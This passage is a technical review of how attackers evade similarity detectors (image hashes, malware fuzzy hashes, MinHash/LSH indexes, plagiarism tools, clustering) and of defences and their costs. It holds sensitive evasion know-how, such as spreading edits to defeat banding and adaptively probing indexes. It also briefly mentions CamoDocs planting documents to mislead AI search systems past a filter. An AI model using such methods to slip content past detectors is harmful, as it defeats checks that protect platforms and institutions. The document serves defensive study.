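| PhotoDNA | Up to 5,000 queries | Up to 92% |
| Eight learned hashes | Up to 1,500 queries | 20.6% on average |
| Eight learned hashes | Full knowledge | 98.6% on average |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because Sun and colleagues counted an attack as successful when more than 20% of the bits differed, and allowed larger changes to the picture. Their largest attacks changed a typical colour value by about 50 steps out of 255, which is easy to see. Even the smallest, at about 11 steps, succeeded every time against most of the undefended hashes.

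Differences in the type of hash and the attacker's access explain most of the apparent disagreement. PDQ resists an attacker who can make only a few queries, but not one who can make millions. Learned hashes are only moderately vulnerable to an attacker without access to the neural network, but almost defenceless against one who has it. PhotoDNA seems weak even against limited black-box attacks.

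If companies moved the check onto users' devices, the hash function would be easier to access because every user would have a copy to experiment with. *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (2021) studies proposals of this kind, in which a phone computes the hash before an encrypted service sends the picture.

One of the eight learned hashes also shows the limits of training against known attacks. Its developers trained it on altered images, and *DINOHash* presents it as resistant to adversarial attack, but the white-box attacker in Sun and colleagues' tests evaded it every time.

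### Adding random errors to the hash

Madden and colleagues suggest a simple defence, flipping 10% of the hash's bits at random so that each query gives an attacker less reliable information. This cut the success rate of the best attack on PhotoDNA from 92% to 27%, and the best result against NeuralHash from 28% to 2%.

The random flips also affect comparisons that no one is trying to manipulate. If the detector flips bits in one of the two hashes, an edited copy that differed in 10% of its bits will differ in about 18%, and an unrelated image that differed in 30% will differ in about 34%. The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 16, so the detector will make more mistakes at any threshold. If the detector chooses new bits to flip every time, an attacker could also repeat each query and average the answers.

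### Certified training

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change smaller than a stated size will turn a match into a non-match. Below that size, it rules out better attacks, which tests with existing attacks can't do.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CertPHash*, build the guarantee into a new hash. They train a neural network to imitate PDQ or PhotoDNA and, at each training step, calculate the full range of hashes that small changes to an image could produce.

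Their example of this calculation is a toy network with three layers that multiply their input by 2, 3 and 4, with any negative result replaced by zero between layers. Suppose the input can be anything from −1 to 2. The first layer gives a result between −2 and 4, and replacing negative numbers with zero narrows this to 0 to 4. The second layer gives a range of 0 to 12, and the third gives 0 to 48. No input between −1 and 2 can therefore produce an output outside 0 to 48.

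In the real network, the starting range contains every picture within a chosen distance of the original. If every hash in the final range still matches the original's hash, no change within that distance can evade detection. The training penalises wide ranges and different pictures whose ranges come too close together. Without the second penalty, the network could learn to give every picture the same hash, which would prevent evasion but make the hash useless.

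For photographs of 64 by 64 pixels, the most heavily protected network was certified on all 10,000 test images against changes of up to 8 steps out of 255 in every colour value. A network trained on examples of attacks, without the range calculation, was certified on only 0.01% of them. Yang and colleagues then attacked the networks with a kind of change that the certificate didn't cover. The attack succeeded 1% of the time against the most heavily protected network, 69% against the one trained on attacks and 89% against an ordinary imitation of PhotoDNA.

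The guarantee doesn't cover rotation or cropping, although the researchers included both in training and tested them separately. They applied 16 kinds of ordinary edits and measured how well each hash separated the edited copies from unrelated pictures, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The certified network averaged 0.98, compared with 0.92 for PDQ and 0.93 for PhotoDNA. The network's score fell to 0.84 when a crop kept only half the width and height.

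A certificate also offers little protection against changes much larger than the certified size. On larger pictures, Sun and colleagues allowed white-box attacks to make such changes, and the attacks evaded the CertPHash imitation of PhotoDNA 94% of the time.

Switching to a new hash is also difficult because the platform has to recompute the hash of every reference image. Many platforms hold only the hashes of illegal images so that they don't have to store or exchange the images.

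### Hardening the reference and taking a vote

Sun and colleagues propose DualShield, a defence that works with an existing hash and has two parts.

In the first part, hardening, the owner makes small changes to the image before publishing it. These changes move it away from the matching boundary, so that altered copies are more likely to match. The search for them resembles an attack run in reverse. The owner then publishes only the hardened version and uses it as the reference, so an attacker has to start from a picture that is harder to disguise.

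The second part replaces a single comparison with many. The detector adds new random noise to the reference and the submission before each comparison of their hashes, and flags the pair if most of the comparisons match. An attacker may find a precise change that fools one comparison, but random noise tends to disrupt that change.

The vote also provides a certificate. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and a noisy comparison matches with probability at least p, the match is safe against any change to the submission smaller than

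R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a fraction p of a standard normal distribution lies. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in all colour values, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so R is about 0.32. At p = 0.5 the vote is tied and R is zero.

The formula comes from the worst case. The noisy versions of a submission form a cloud around it, and altering the submission moves the whole cloud. If 90% of the cloud lies on the matching side, the worst case is a flat boundary 1.28 standard deviations from the centre, with the attacker moving the submission straight towards it. A change of 0.16, half the certified radius, would still leave at least 74% of the cloud on the matching side. The share could fall to 50% only if the change reached 0.32.

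The detector can't compute p exactly, so it estimates a lower limit from a sample. Sun and colleagues used σ = 0.10 and 5,000 noisy comparisons per pair. Even if all 5,000 match, the lower limit on p at 99.9% confidence is 0.9986, which gives a radius of 0.2993. Seven of the eight hashes had exactly this average radius, the largest the test could give with these settings, so their identical figures don't show that they are equally robust.

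A radius of 0.3 is also very small for a picture of this size. It covers a one-step change to about 5,800 of the 786,432 colour values, or a change of less than a tenth of a step to all of them. The smallest attack in the experiments was more than 130 times larger than this radius. The certificate therefore can't explain DualShield's success against these attacks, and the evidence for that success is purely experimental.

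### What DualShield achieved

| Version | White-box success | Black-box success | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original hashes | 98.6% | 20.6% | None for most |
| Voting only | 43.8% | 18.0% | 0.252 |
| Voting and hardening | 11.8% | 1.3% | 0.299 |

Voting alone more than halved the success rate of white-box attacks but barely affected black-box attacks, where most of the improvement came from hardening. With both voting and hardening, white-box attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time at the smallest size, 4.6% at the middle size and 30.8% at the largest, which also damages the picture most. Success rates varied widely between hashes, from zero for the two CertPHash networks to an average of 43.7% for SimDINO.

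One of those zeros is meaningless because the CertPHash imitation of PDQ matched every pair of unrelated images at the threshold in these tests, with or without DualShield. Leaving it out raises the average attack success rates with DualShield to about 13.5% for white-box attacks and 1.5% for black-box ones. For six of the remaining seven hashes, false matches stayed at or below 0.3%, so the defence didn't work on those hashes simply by accepting more pairs.

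An attack designed to defeat the vote might do better than those tested, and Sun and colleagues list stronger adaptive attacks as future work.

The certificate excludes cropping, rotation and other edits that move pixels. Rotating a picture by two degrees changes most of its colour values, so the measured distance is large even though a viewer sees the same picture. DualShield also made some hashes worse at recognising ordinary edits. On the mildest edits in the test, a hash called SSCD missed 0.5% of edited copies without the defence and 23.6% with it, mainly because of cropping and rotation. A submitter might therefore evade that detector by cropping the picture, without using a sophisticated attack.

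Hardening is also limited to images that the owner controls before publication. That may suit a photo agency, but not a platform trying to block illegal images that already circulate. An attacker who has the unhardened original can alter that instead. Sun and colleagues describe the changes made by hardening as imperceptible, but report visible differences in texture for some hashes. On a common measure of visual similarity, where 1 means identical, hardened images averaged 0.70 for DINOHash and 0.99 for the imitation of PDQ.

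Voting takes a lot of computation because each noisy comparison requires new hashes. A platform with a large reference set could use it only on a few candidates, and an attacker who evaded the search for those candidates would also avoid the vote.

Another add-on, *RD-PHash*, is designed for older hashes that break a picture into wave patterns, as PDQ does. Its developers report that it resists attacks better than CertPHash does, but it doesn't yet offer a certificate.

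### Digests for malware and other files

Malware analysts have a similar problem, since most new malware is a slightly altered version of an older file. They compare files using similarity digests, or fuzzy hashes. *Half-Moon Cookie* (2026), a paper on private checks against malware lists, names TLSH, ssdeep and sdhash as the most common, and notes that the malware databases VirusTotal and VirusShare use them.

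ssdeep summarises a file as a sequence of pieces. It chooses where to cut according to the content, so inserting a few bytes near the start doesn't shift every later cut, and it reduces each piece to a short code. *SIREN* (2025), which uses ssdeep to identify software on supercomputers, explains how it compares two digests. It counts the edits needed to turn one into the other and converts the result to a score from 0 to 100.

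An ssdeep digest keeps a file's pieces in order, so moving large blocks around lowers the score. Executable programs often allow such moves without a change in behaviour. Tan points out that two files of very different sizes may also fail to match, because ssdeep chooses its piece size partly from the file's length and can't compare digests made with different piece sizes.

Small changes lower the similarity score most when they are scattered through a file. Azarafrooz and Brock (2019), in *Fuzzy Hashing as Perturbation-Consistent Adversarial Kernel Embedding*, cite a finding that the score always falls to zero once changes across a file affect more than 70 bytes. *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (2024) reports that small changes spread evenly through a file defeat ssdeep nearly every time. Thein, Pitropakis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of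 Hash-based Malware Clustering via K-Means*, write that an attacker has to alter large portions of a file before the score drops much. That is true if the changes are bunched together, but a few dozen spread-out changes can alter every piece, for the same reason that replacing every fifth word removed every shared shingle from the 100-word passage.

sdhash instead picks out distinctive sequences of 64 bytes and records them without regard to order. Its score estimates the share of these sequences that two files have in common, so moving blocks has little effect. Azarafrooz and Brock report that it can still recognise a file after random changes to as much as 1.1% of the content. Its digests are longer, at 2% to 3% of the file's size, and comparisons are slow. Raff and Nicholas (2017), in *Lempel-Ziv Jaccard Distance, an Effective Alternative to Ssdeep and Sdhash*, note that an attacker can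 deliberately lower sdhash's score, and that the score can depend on which of the two files comes first.

TLSH counts short patterns of bytes throughout the file and records roughly how common each group of patterns is. It compares files by the distance between their digests, which is 0 when the digests are the same and larger when the files are less similar. Moving a block changes only the patterns at its edges, and scattered changes shift the counts gradually. Adding a large amount of unrelated content should increase the distance more, since that changes the overall mix of patterns. *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques* (2025) describes TLSH as the most widely adopted fuzzy hash and attributes this to its speed and its ability to handle large collections.

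| Digest | What it summarises | Moving large blocks | Small scattered changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ssdeep | Pieces of the file, in order | Lowers the score | Can reduce the score to zero |
| sdhash | Distinctive 64-byte sequences, in any order | Little effect | Tolerates about 1.1% random change |
| TLSH | How common short byte patterns are | Little effect | Gradual increase in distance |

Raff and Nicholas propose a fourth digest, LZJD, that breaks a file into substrings the way some compression software does. To compare two files, it estimates the Jaccard similarity of their sets of substrings with a method much like MinHash. In their tests, LZJD was better than ssdeep and sdhash at matching fragments to their source and at recognising files with random errors. They acknowledge that an attacker could lower its score too.

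Azarafrooz and Brock trained a machine-learning model to produce digests, using 80,000 malicious Windows programs and randomly altered copies of them. Its digests were more stable than those of ssdeep and sdhash as the number of random changes grew. But resistance to random changes is weak evidence of resistance to deliberate ones, and the training requires a digest that responds smoothly to its input, the property that white-box attackers exploit in learned image hashes.

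### Measurements on malware

Recent comparisons of these digests mostly measure how well they group malware that nobody has altered to defeat them. Thein and colleagues collected Windows malware from January to March 2024 and grouped it using ssdeep, TLSH and a third hash based on the list of libraries a program uses. TLSH separated malware families more clearly than ssdeep, which distinguished a few families, such as WannaCry, but mixed most of the others together. The evidence is fairly weak because it rests largely on plots, and because the researchers grouped the digests by converting them into lists of numbers instead of using each digest's own comparison method.

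Results are more mixed in Tan's experiment with functions from the Mirai malware. Tan ranks TLSH above ssdeep overall, and TLSH finds more of the true matches at the strictest thresholds. But ssdeep finds more at looser thresholds, where each digest wrongly flags about 1% to 5% of the non-matching pairs.

| Digest and threshold | Same-name pairs flagged | Other pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ssdeep, score of at least 5 | 62.5% | 5.0% |
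| TLSH, distance of at most 80 | 47.9% | 4.7% |
| ssdeep, score of at least 60 | 43.4% | 1.4% |
| TLSH, distance of at most 60 | 36.0% | 1.6% |
| ssdeep, score of at least 80 | 23.6% | 0.3% |
| TLSH, distance of at most 40 | 27.2% | 0.3% |

TLSH ranks higher than ssdeep overall, mainly because a looser threshold lets it find far more matches, while ssdeep never finds more than 62.5%. But at a distance threshold of 200, TLSH flags 67% of the non-matching pairs along with 94% of the true matches. The experiment compared short functions translated into a common code, so the results may not apply to whole files.

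Part of the difficulty is a lack of suitable data. *A Unified Evaluation of Learning-Based Similarity Techniques for Malware Detection* (2026) couldn't include ssdeep or TLSH because its dataset contained measurements of malware files but not the files themselves. Large collections that researchers are allowed to share often require expensive licences.

Neither Thein and colleagues nor Tan tested packing, which compresses or encrypts a program and adds code that restores it when it runs. Packing can change nearly every stored byte, so the packed file's digest may have almost nothing in common with the original's. An analyst can try to unpack the file before computing the digest, or run it in isolation and compare its behaviour with that of known malware. But running every file takes much more time and computing power, and some malware behaves differently when it detects that it is being observed.

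## Search indexes: learning from a detector's answers

A large detector compares each submission with very few of the documents it holds. At a thousand comparisons a second, checking one essay against a billion documents would take nearly 12 days. The detector therefore keeps an index that lists documents by their features and returns the few that share a feature with the submission. Later stages never check a source that the index misses, so a submitter who can keep the source off this shortlist doesn't have to disguise the copying well enough to pass a close comparison.

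### How banding picks candidates

The usual index for text is called banding. *SEDD* (2025), a system for removing duplicates from training data, describes MinHash with banding as the standard method for language models. The detector divides a document's MinHash values into b bands of r values each. Two documents become candidates if they agree on every value in at least one band. *Towards EnergyGPT* (2025) derives the chance of this for two documents with Jaccard similarity s:

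1. The documents agree on any one MinHash value with probability s.
2. They agree on all r values in a band with probability s^r, so the band fails to match with probability 1 − s^r.
3. All b bands fail with probability (1 − s^r)^b.
4. At least one band matches with probability 1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

With 32 bands of four values and a similarity of 0.5, each band matches with probability 0.0625. All 32 fail about 13% of the time, so the pair becomes a candidate about 87% of the time.

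| Similarity | 32 bands of 4 | 20 bands of 13 | 5 bands of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.002 | Near 0 |
| 0.8 | Near 1 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | Near 1 | 0.997 | 0.31 |

The middle setting comes from an example in NVIDIA's *Fuzzy Duplicate Removal*, a guide to its software for cleaning training data. The software library datasketch chooses the last setting for a threshold of 0.9 and 128 MinHash values. By the formula, that setting misses more than two thirds of the pairs that score exactly 0.9. Users can configure the library to give missed copies more weight.

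More bands mean fewer missed copies but more false candidates, while longer bands have the opposite effect. *Deduplication in a massive clinical note dataset* (2017) measured this tradeoff on hospital notes. It found settings that missed no copies in its data but returned some false candidates, though nobody had edited those notes to avoid a match.

Someone disguising a copy can exploit the steep drop in the formula by spreading out the edits. Replacing ten adjacent words in the earlier 100-word passage left a similarity of about 0.75, so with 32 bands of four, the copy is almost certain to become a candidate. Spreading the ten replacements evenly lowered the similarity to about 0.32, which reduces the chance to about 27%.

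### Guarantees for submissions chosen in advance

The probabilities in the table come from the hash functions, which the operator draws at random when building the index. Nothing is random after that, so a particular copy either becomes a candidate every time or never does.

The formula is therefore an oblivious guarantee, meaning it holds for submissions chosen without seeing the index's earlier answers. An adaptive guarantee would also hold for a submitter who uses each answer to choose the next submission. *Breaking the Quadratic Barrier* (2025) explains that this is difficult because each answer depends on the data structure's random choices, so later queries based on those answers become correlated with those choices.

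*Efficient Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (Andoni, Haris and colleagues, 2026) defines an adaptive guarantee in terms of a game. The attacker picks the stored items and knows the algorithm, but not its random choices. The attacker sends up to Q queries, seeing each answer before choosing the next query, and wins if any answer is wrong. An index is robust if every strategy has only a small chance of winning.

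### How an attacker finds a miss

Kapralov, Makarov and Sohler (2024), in *On the adversarial robustness of Locality-Sensitive Hashing in Hamming space*, showed that an adversary can win this game quickly against a standard index for fingerprints made of bits. The index has many tables, and each table matches two fingerprints if they agree at every position in a random selection of bit positions. A table works much like a band. If a stored item is within r bits of the query, the index should return an item within cr bits of it, where c is greater than 1.

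A toy index with 12-bit fingerprints and three tables should find copies that differ from a stored item in up to two bits.

| Table | Bits it reads |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 5, 9 |
| B | 2, 5, 11 |
| C | 3, 7, 12 |

Of the 66 ways to change two bits, only three leave no table with a match: bit 5 together with bit 3, 7 or 12. Random guessing would take about 22 attempts on average to find one.

An attacker who doesn't know which bits each table reads can change bits one at a time until the index stops returning the item. Suppose the attacker changes bits 4, 3, 2, 8 and 5, in that order. Changing bit 3 stops table C from matching, bit 2 stops table B and bit 5 stops table A, so the item disappears at bit 5. Every table that still matched just before the last change must read bit 5. The attacker keeps that change and undoes the others, and the index returns the item again because table C still matches.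 The attacker then changes bits 10, 6 and 7 in turn, and the item disappears at bit 7. Changing only bits 5 and 7 hides the item from all three tables.

The proof follows the same steps, starting with a random copy slightly closer than r bits to the stored item. On average, such a copy matches in only a few tables. Moving it out to cr bits almost always ends these matches, and a binary search, which halves the range of possible bits with each query, finds the change responsible. Each round makes one permanent change and stops at least one more table from matching, so the copy is still within r bits when the last table stops matching.

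If the index has probability δ of missing a nearby copy chosen in advance, the adaptive attack needs at most a constant multiple of log(cr) · log(1/δ) queries, while random search needs on the order of 1/δ. When δ is one in a million, 1/δ is a million and log(1/δ) is about 20. Adding tables is therefore a weak defence in theory, because doubling their number roughly squares the number of queries random search needs but only doubles the number the adaptive attack needs.

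### What the theorem assumes and the experiments found

The theorem requires that no other stored item lie within 2cr bits of the original. Otherwise, the index might return a neighbour, and the attacker couldn't tell when it had stopped returning the original. The theorem guarantees success only about a quarter of the time, but the attacker can repeat the attack with new random choices.

The constants in Kapralov and colleagues' formal theorem are so large that its conditions can hold only if the reference set has more than 100 trillion items, although they call their assumptions mild. The theorem shows how the work the attack requires grows, but the evidence for indexes of realistic size comes from the experiments.

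Kapralov and colleagues tested the attack on datasets of up to 10,000 items, including handwritten digits, records of website visits and descriptions of mushrooms. They started the attack from the stored item itself, which worked better than starting further away. Random search was faster with very few tables, but the adaptive attack had a large advantage with even a modest number of them.

On most of the datasets, however, the attack reliably found misses only at distances well beyond r, where the index is not guaranteed to find a copy. The stored items in the real datasets were also less isolated than the theorem requires. The experiments show a real weakness, but more tables made the attack harder, and Kapralov and colleagues suggest that adding some might be enough to stop it in practice.

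### From the theorem to a working detector

Text is harder to control than a string of bits, because a writer can't change one MinHash value directly and replacing a word changes several shingles at once. But the basic weakness remains. With 32 bands of four values each, a copy with a similarity of 0.5 matches its source in only two bands on average, so a few well-placed edits could hide it.

Other studies have adaptively attacked MinHash in a different task, estimating how many distinct items a set contains. *Unmasking Vulnerabilities* (2024) attacks three types of MinHash summary used for this, and *One Attack to Rule Them All* (2024) extends the method to a broader class of summaries. *Breaking the Quadratic Barrier* puts the limit for a summary of k values at about k² queries, which is roughly 16,000 for 128 values, ignoring smaller factors. That makes it unlikely that MinHash is immune,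 but it doesn't predict how many queries it would take to defeat a banded index. *Adversarially Robust Approximate Furthest Neighbor* (2026) describes an adaptive attack on a standard index that finds the least similar item instead of similar ones.

The isolation assumption often holds in plagiarism detection, because most documents have little in common. A text with many mirrored copies is harder to hide, since the index may return a mirror even when it misses the original. Deduplicating the reference set to save space removes that protection.

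How much a submitter can learn depends on what the detector reveals. The attacker only needs to know whether the index returned the source, and a report that lists matching sources shows this directly. A flag without a list of sources is less informative, because its absence could mean either that the index missed the source or that the pair scored below the threshold, though either result would satisfy an evader. A submitter who sees no results, as when only a teacher receives them, has no answers to learn from.

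Withholding the detector's answers helps only if the hash functions are secret. The NVIDIA example sets its seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices, to 42. The datasketch library also generates its hash functions from a seed. Anyone who knows the software, its settings and the seed can calculate, without querying the detector, whether two documents will share a band. It isn't clear how many operators keep the example settings, but an operator building a new index can choose a secret seed with no extra work.

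### Defences and their costs

| Defence | What it protects against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Index without false negatives | Missing any fingerprint within a chosen distance | More tables or false candidates as the distance grows |
| Hidden or refreshed random choices | Learning from earlier answers | Many copies of the index, or repeated rebuilding |
| Exact check of candidates | False matches | One full comparison per candidate |
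| Limits on repeated checks | Long series of trial submissions | Fewer reports for honest writers |
| Property-preserving hashing | Misses in the final comparison | Long digests and slow comparisons |

None of these defences restores the similarity that edits remove, so even a perfect index of five-word shingles would miss the version of the passage with every fifth word replaced.

### Indexes without false negatives

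An index can guarantee finding every match within a small distance. If a detector splits a 64-bit fingerprint into four blocks and looks up each one separately, three changed bits can affect at most three blocks. At least one block still matches, whichever bits the attacker chooses.

This method needs much more computation at larger distances. Tolerating 20 changed bits in a 256-bit image hash requires splitting the hash into 21 blocks of about 12 bits each. A 12-bit block has only 4,096 possible values, so in a collection of a billion images each lookup would return about 244,000 candidates by chance.

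*CoveringLSH* (Pagh, 2015) gives a more efficient set of hash functions with the same guarantee. For small enough distances, it takes little or no more work than a standard index. Pham and Pagh made the method faster in *Scalability and Total Recall with Fast CoveringLSH* (2016) and found it competitive with ordinary indexes at distances up to 20 bits. But an 80% threshold on the image hash PDQ allows 51 differing bits, well outside that range. *Locality-Sensitive Hashing without False Negatives for l_p* (2016) extends the idea to other measures of distance.

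Kapralov and colleagues recommend such indexes for sensitive uses. The guarantee covers correctness but not speed, and they think an adaptive attacker might be able to find queries that take far longer than average, though they didn't test this. A detector that gives up on slow queries would then miss the match.

### Hiding and refreshing the random choices

Keeping the hash functions secret isn't enough, because the attack by Kapralov and colleagues works even when they are secret. The index's answers must also reveal little about the functions. One approach is to treat the index's random choices as private data and protect them with differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that they disclose little about the data behind them.

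The operator builds many independent copies of the index. For each query, the detector searches a random sample of the copies, counts how many find a match, adds noise to the count and answers yes if the result is high enough. *On Differential Privacy for Adaptively Solving Search Problems via Sketching* (2025) shows that, ignoring smaller factors, about √Q copies are enough for Q queries, so a million queries would need roughly a thousand copies. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (2026) notes that the number of copies to search rises with the number of stored items close to the query.

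A noisy yes-or-no answer doesn't identify which source the detector should show. Andoni and colleagues split the reference set into groups, get a noisy answer for each group, and search in full any group whose answer is yes. Their method works for any reference set but is slower. For a billion fingerprints and c = 2, the main term in the search time rises from about 1,000 steps for a standard index to about 250,000, which is still far fewer than a billion.

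They also show that an index can be robust if it returns a random choice from all the stored items within distance r. The answer then depends on which items are close, not on which tables happened to match. This needs no extra √Q copies, but it becomes slow if many items lie just outside that distance. An attacker who can add items to the reference set could cause this slowdown. For short fingerprints, a third option is to build enough tables that, with high probability, the index answers every possible query correctly. This multiplies the storage by roughly the number of bits in a fingerprint.

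Kapralov and colleagues tried two defences of this kind with limited memory. One searched a random sample of index copies and returned any match. It resisted the attack better than an ordinary index with the same number of hash functions, and often better than one with more. Queries that evaded it once were often caught when repeated, so a plagiarist couldn't rely on a successful trial before handing in the final version. The other defence used differential privacy. It leaked less information but missed more copies, because the added noise sometimes made it report no match even when every sampled index had found one.

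A simpler approach is to change the random choices regularly. *Half-Moon Cookie* hashes the file with a new secret key at each full check, so an attacker can't learn about one hash function over several checks. Its designers assume, but don't prove, that it is hard to cause a miss without knowing the key. Each full check takes more work as the blocklist grows.

A university could change its index less often, for example by building a new one after the deadline and searching it once for each final submission. To apply new MinHash functions, the operator needs the original documents. If the fingerprints are made of bits, the operator can keep them and choose new bit positions for the tables.

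### Exact checks and limits on trials

An exact check compares each candidate's full content with the submission. NVIDIA's software offers this check as a setting, with a threshold of 0.8. *LSHBloom* (2024), designed to save memory, instead marks a document as a duplicate if any band matches.

Because an exact check removes false candidates, the operator can make the first search less strict. Using 64 bands of four instead of 32 raises the chance of finding a copy with a similarity of 0.3 from 23% to 41%, but it also roughly doubles the number of false candidates. With 64 bands, about 6,400 of every million documents with a similarity of only 0.1 would need an exact check.

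The final threshold still determines what counts as a match. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, removed near-duplicates from a collection of news articles at a similarity threshold of 0.8, which left related versions with similarities of 0.5 to 0.8. When a model had trained on one of these versions but not on the exact article being tested, a standard test wrongly identified the article as training data 92% to 99% of the time. A collection that has passed a duplicate check may still contain close copies.

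Limits on repeated checks slow an adaptive attack without changing the index. Turnitin's limit on similarity reports makes a long series of trials difficult, especially since students share their attempts with their instructor, according to Turnitin's *Generating a new Similarity Report after resubmission*.

A separate Turnitin tool, Draft Coach, weakens that limit. It produces similarity reports inside a word processor if the institution has enabled it. University of Reading's *Turnitin Draft Coach* says that students can run three checks per document. But University of Alabama's *Turnitin Draft Coach FAQ* says there is no limit on the number of documents, and that students who need more checks can create a new one. The remaining obstacle is that doing this repeatedly by hand is tedious. A limit per student per assignment would be harder to get around, but it would also restrict honest students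 who use the reports to find missing citations.

Moss limits each user to 100 submissions a day. It began enforcing the limit in 2022, after robots had been sending tens of thousands of jobs a day, according to Stanford's *A System for Detecting Software Similarity*. Anyone can now get an account, so a student can compare a copied program with its source before handing it in. Such limits offer no protection when the submitter can run the detector on their own computer.

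### Property-preserving hashing

Property-preserving hashing replaces an approximate fingerprint with a digest designed for testing one exact property, such as whether two pictures differ by more than a set amount. In a robust version, even an attacker who knows the hash function has only a negligible chance of finding two inputs that are within the limit but that a comparison of their digests wrongly places outside it. An ordinary perceptual hash doesn't have this guarantee.

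Asghar, Zhang and Kaafar (2025), in *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates*, built such a hash for pictures. It adds up the increases in colour values between two pictures, adds up the decreases separately, and reports a match if each total is below half the threshold t. To evade it, an attacker has to change the picture by more than the threshold allows, which may visibly damage the picture if the threshold is high. The robustness guarantee covers missed matches but not false matches. Like the certificates for learned image hashes, it offers little help against rotation or cropping.

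For a threshold t and a picture with n colour values, the digest takes about t · log₂(n) bits, and the running time grows with t². For a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, the digest is shorter than the picture only if t is below about 650, which is an average change of less than one brightness step per pixel.

Asghar and colleagues divided colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels into 1,000 blocks. Each block took 0.0128 seconds at a 1% change and up to 0.2641 seconds at 14%. Processing the blocks one after another would take about 13 seconds at 1% and more than four minutes at 14%, though a detector could process many at once. Even so, the method is too slow to compare every upload with millions of reference pictures, so a platform would still need an ordinary index to choose the candidates.

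## Clusters: hiding in, splitting and joining groups

The score for a pair of submissions depends only on those two. Once a detector joins pairs into groups, a submission's group also depends on other people's submissions, including any from a saboteur. A student's or app developer's work can therefore end up in a suspicious group even if they haven't changed it.

Detectors form groups because long lists of pairs are hard to read. Ten students who share one program produce 45 pairs, which may be scattered through a report (Maertens, Van Neyghem and colleagues, 2024, *Discovering and exploring cases of educational source code plagiarism with Dolos*). The tool Dolos draws each program as a dot and links two dots if the programs' similarity exceeds a threshold, 83% in one example. Connected dots form a cluster. A teacher can see from the picture whether two students shared code or a solution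 spread through half the class, and the submission times can suggest who had it first.

### One link is enough

Dolos's clusters are another case of single-linkage clustering, so the two closest members alone decide whether two groups merge.

A bridging attack merges two groups by adding items between them. Suppose two groups of essays are 1.0 apart at their nearest points, and the detector joins items no more than 0.3 apart. Adding three evenly spaced items between the groups leaves four gaps of 0.25, so the detector joins every neighbouring pair and the two groups become one. Adding only two would leave gaps of 0.33, which are too wide for the detector to join. Biggio and colleagues trace this attack to earlier work by Dutrisac and Skillicorn.

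Sets of shingles allow the same thing. Take two unrelated documents with 900 shingles each and a threshold of 0.8 for Jaccard similarity. An item with 800 shingles from the first document and 100 from the second shares 800 of 1,000 distinct shingles with the first document, which is just enough for a link. Each further item swaps another 100 shingles, and eight items complete the chain. Crussell and Kegelmeyer (2015), in *Attacking DBSCAN for Fun and Profit*, give the general formula for a threshold T:

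items needed = (1 + T)/(1 − T) − 1

At a threshold of 0.5, two items are enough. The documents at the two ends still have no shingle in common.

A chain can form without sabotage. Successive drafts of a paper form one, and *Chain-detection for DBSCAN* (Held, Beer and Seidl, 2019) notes that a few points of random noise can also connect separate clusters.

### Four ways to change the groups

| Effect | What the submitter does | Result |
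|---|---|---|
| Edge hiding | Moves an item just close enough to one member of a harmless group | Analysts treat the item as harmless |
| Splitting | Alters members of a family of copies until the links between them break | The copies look unrelated, or the family looks small |
| Merging | Adds or alters items to bridge unrelated groups | Innocent work appears beside copied work |
| General disruption | Places bridges throughout the collection | The groups no longer mean anything |

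Edge hiding takes the least effort under single linkage, because the item has to resemble only one member of the group. Crussell and Kegelmeyer call general disruption a "confidence attack", which may lead the operator to abandon the detector, or to keep it and waste time on false alarms.

Unlike the other effects, splitting someone else's group is impossible for an outsider if the threshold is fixed, because adding items can create links but can't remove any. An outsider may be able to do it if the detector chooses its threshold from the data. The person who made the copies can split the group by altering them. *CamoDocs* (2026), a study of documents planted to mislead AI systems that search for their answers, spreads the planted documents so widely that a filter looking for tight groups removed none of them.

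### A few added items among malware and handwritten digits

To measure the damage, Biggio and colleagues compare the grouping before and after an attack:

d = ‖YYᵀ − Y′Y′ᵀ‖

Y is a table with a row for each original item and a column for each group, with a 1 in the column of the item's group and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying Y by its transpose gives a grid with a 1 wherever two items are in the same group. Y′ is the table after the attack, without the added items. The double bars mean squaring every difference between the two grids, adding up the squares and taking the square root.

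If an attack merges the groups {A, B} and {C, D}, four pairs that were in separate groups are now in the same group. Each pair appears twice in the grid, so d is √8, or about 2.8. Merging two groups of ten changes 100 pairs, so joining large groups does the most damage.

The first experiment used samples of 475 malicious programs, described by six features of their web traffic, such as the number of requests and the average length of the addresses. The programs initially formed about nine groups, and the attacker could add up to 25 items. The second experiment used 990 images of handwritten digits in three groups, for 0, 1 and 6, and the attacker could add up to ten images. In both, the attacker knew everything about the data and the algorithm. The table gives averages over five runs.

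| Measure | Malware, about 5% added | Digits, about 1% added |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of the worst-split group, random items | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Pieces of the worst-split group, best bridging attack | 2.8 | 34 |
| Original groups in the most mixed final group, same attack | 1.1 | 1.02 |

Items placed at random had no effect, because each one formed its own group. But two well-placed images, 0.2% of the digits, raised the number of groups from three to 100, the most the experiment allowed.

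Bridges split groups more than they merged them because of how the algorithm set its joining distance. After each added item, it could choose a new distance, and it took whichever one gave the grouping closest to the original. Once a bridge connected two groups, only a shorter distance could separate them, and that also broke up the original groups. A real detector can't choose this way because it has no attack-free grouping to compare against. With a fixed threshold, like the one in Dolos, the same bridges would have merged the groups. The experiments are good evidence that a few items can ruin a grouping, but how much of the damage is splitting and how much is merging depends on how the detector sets its threshold.

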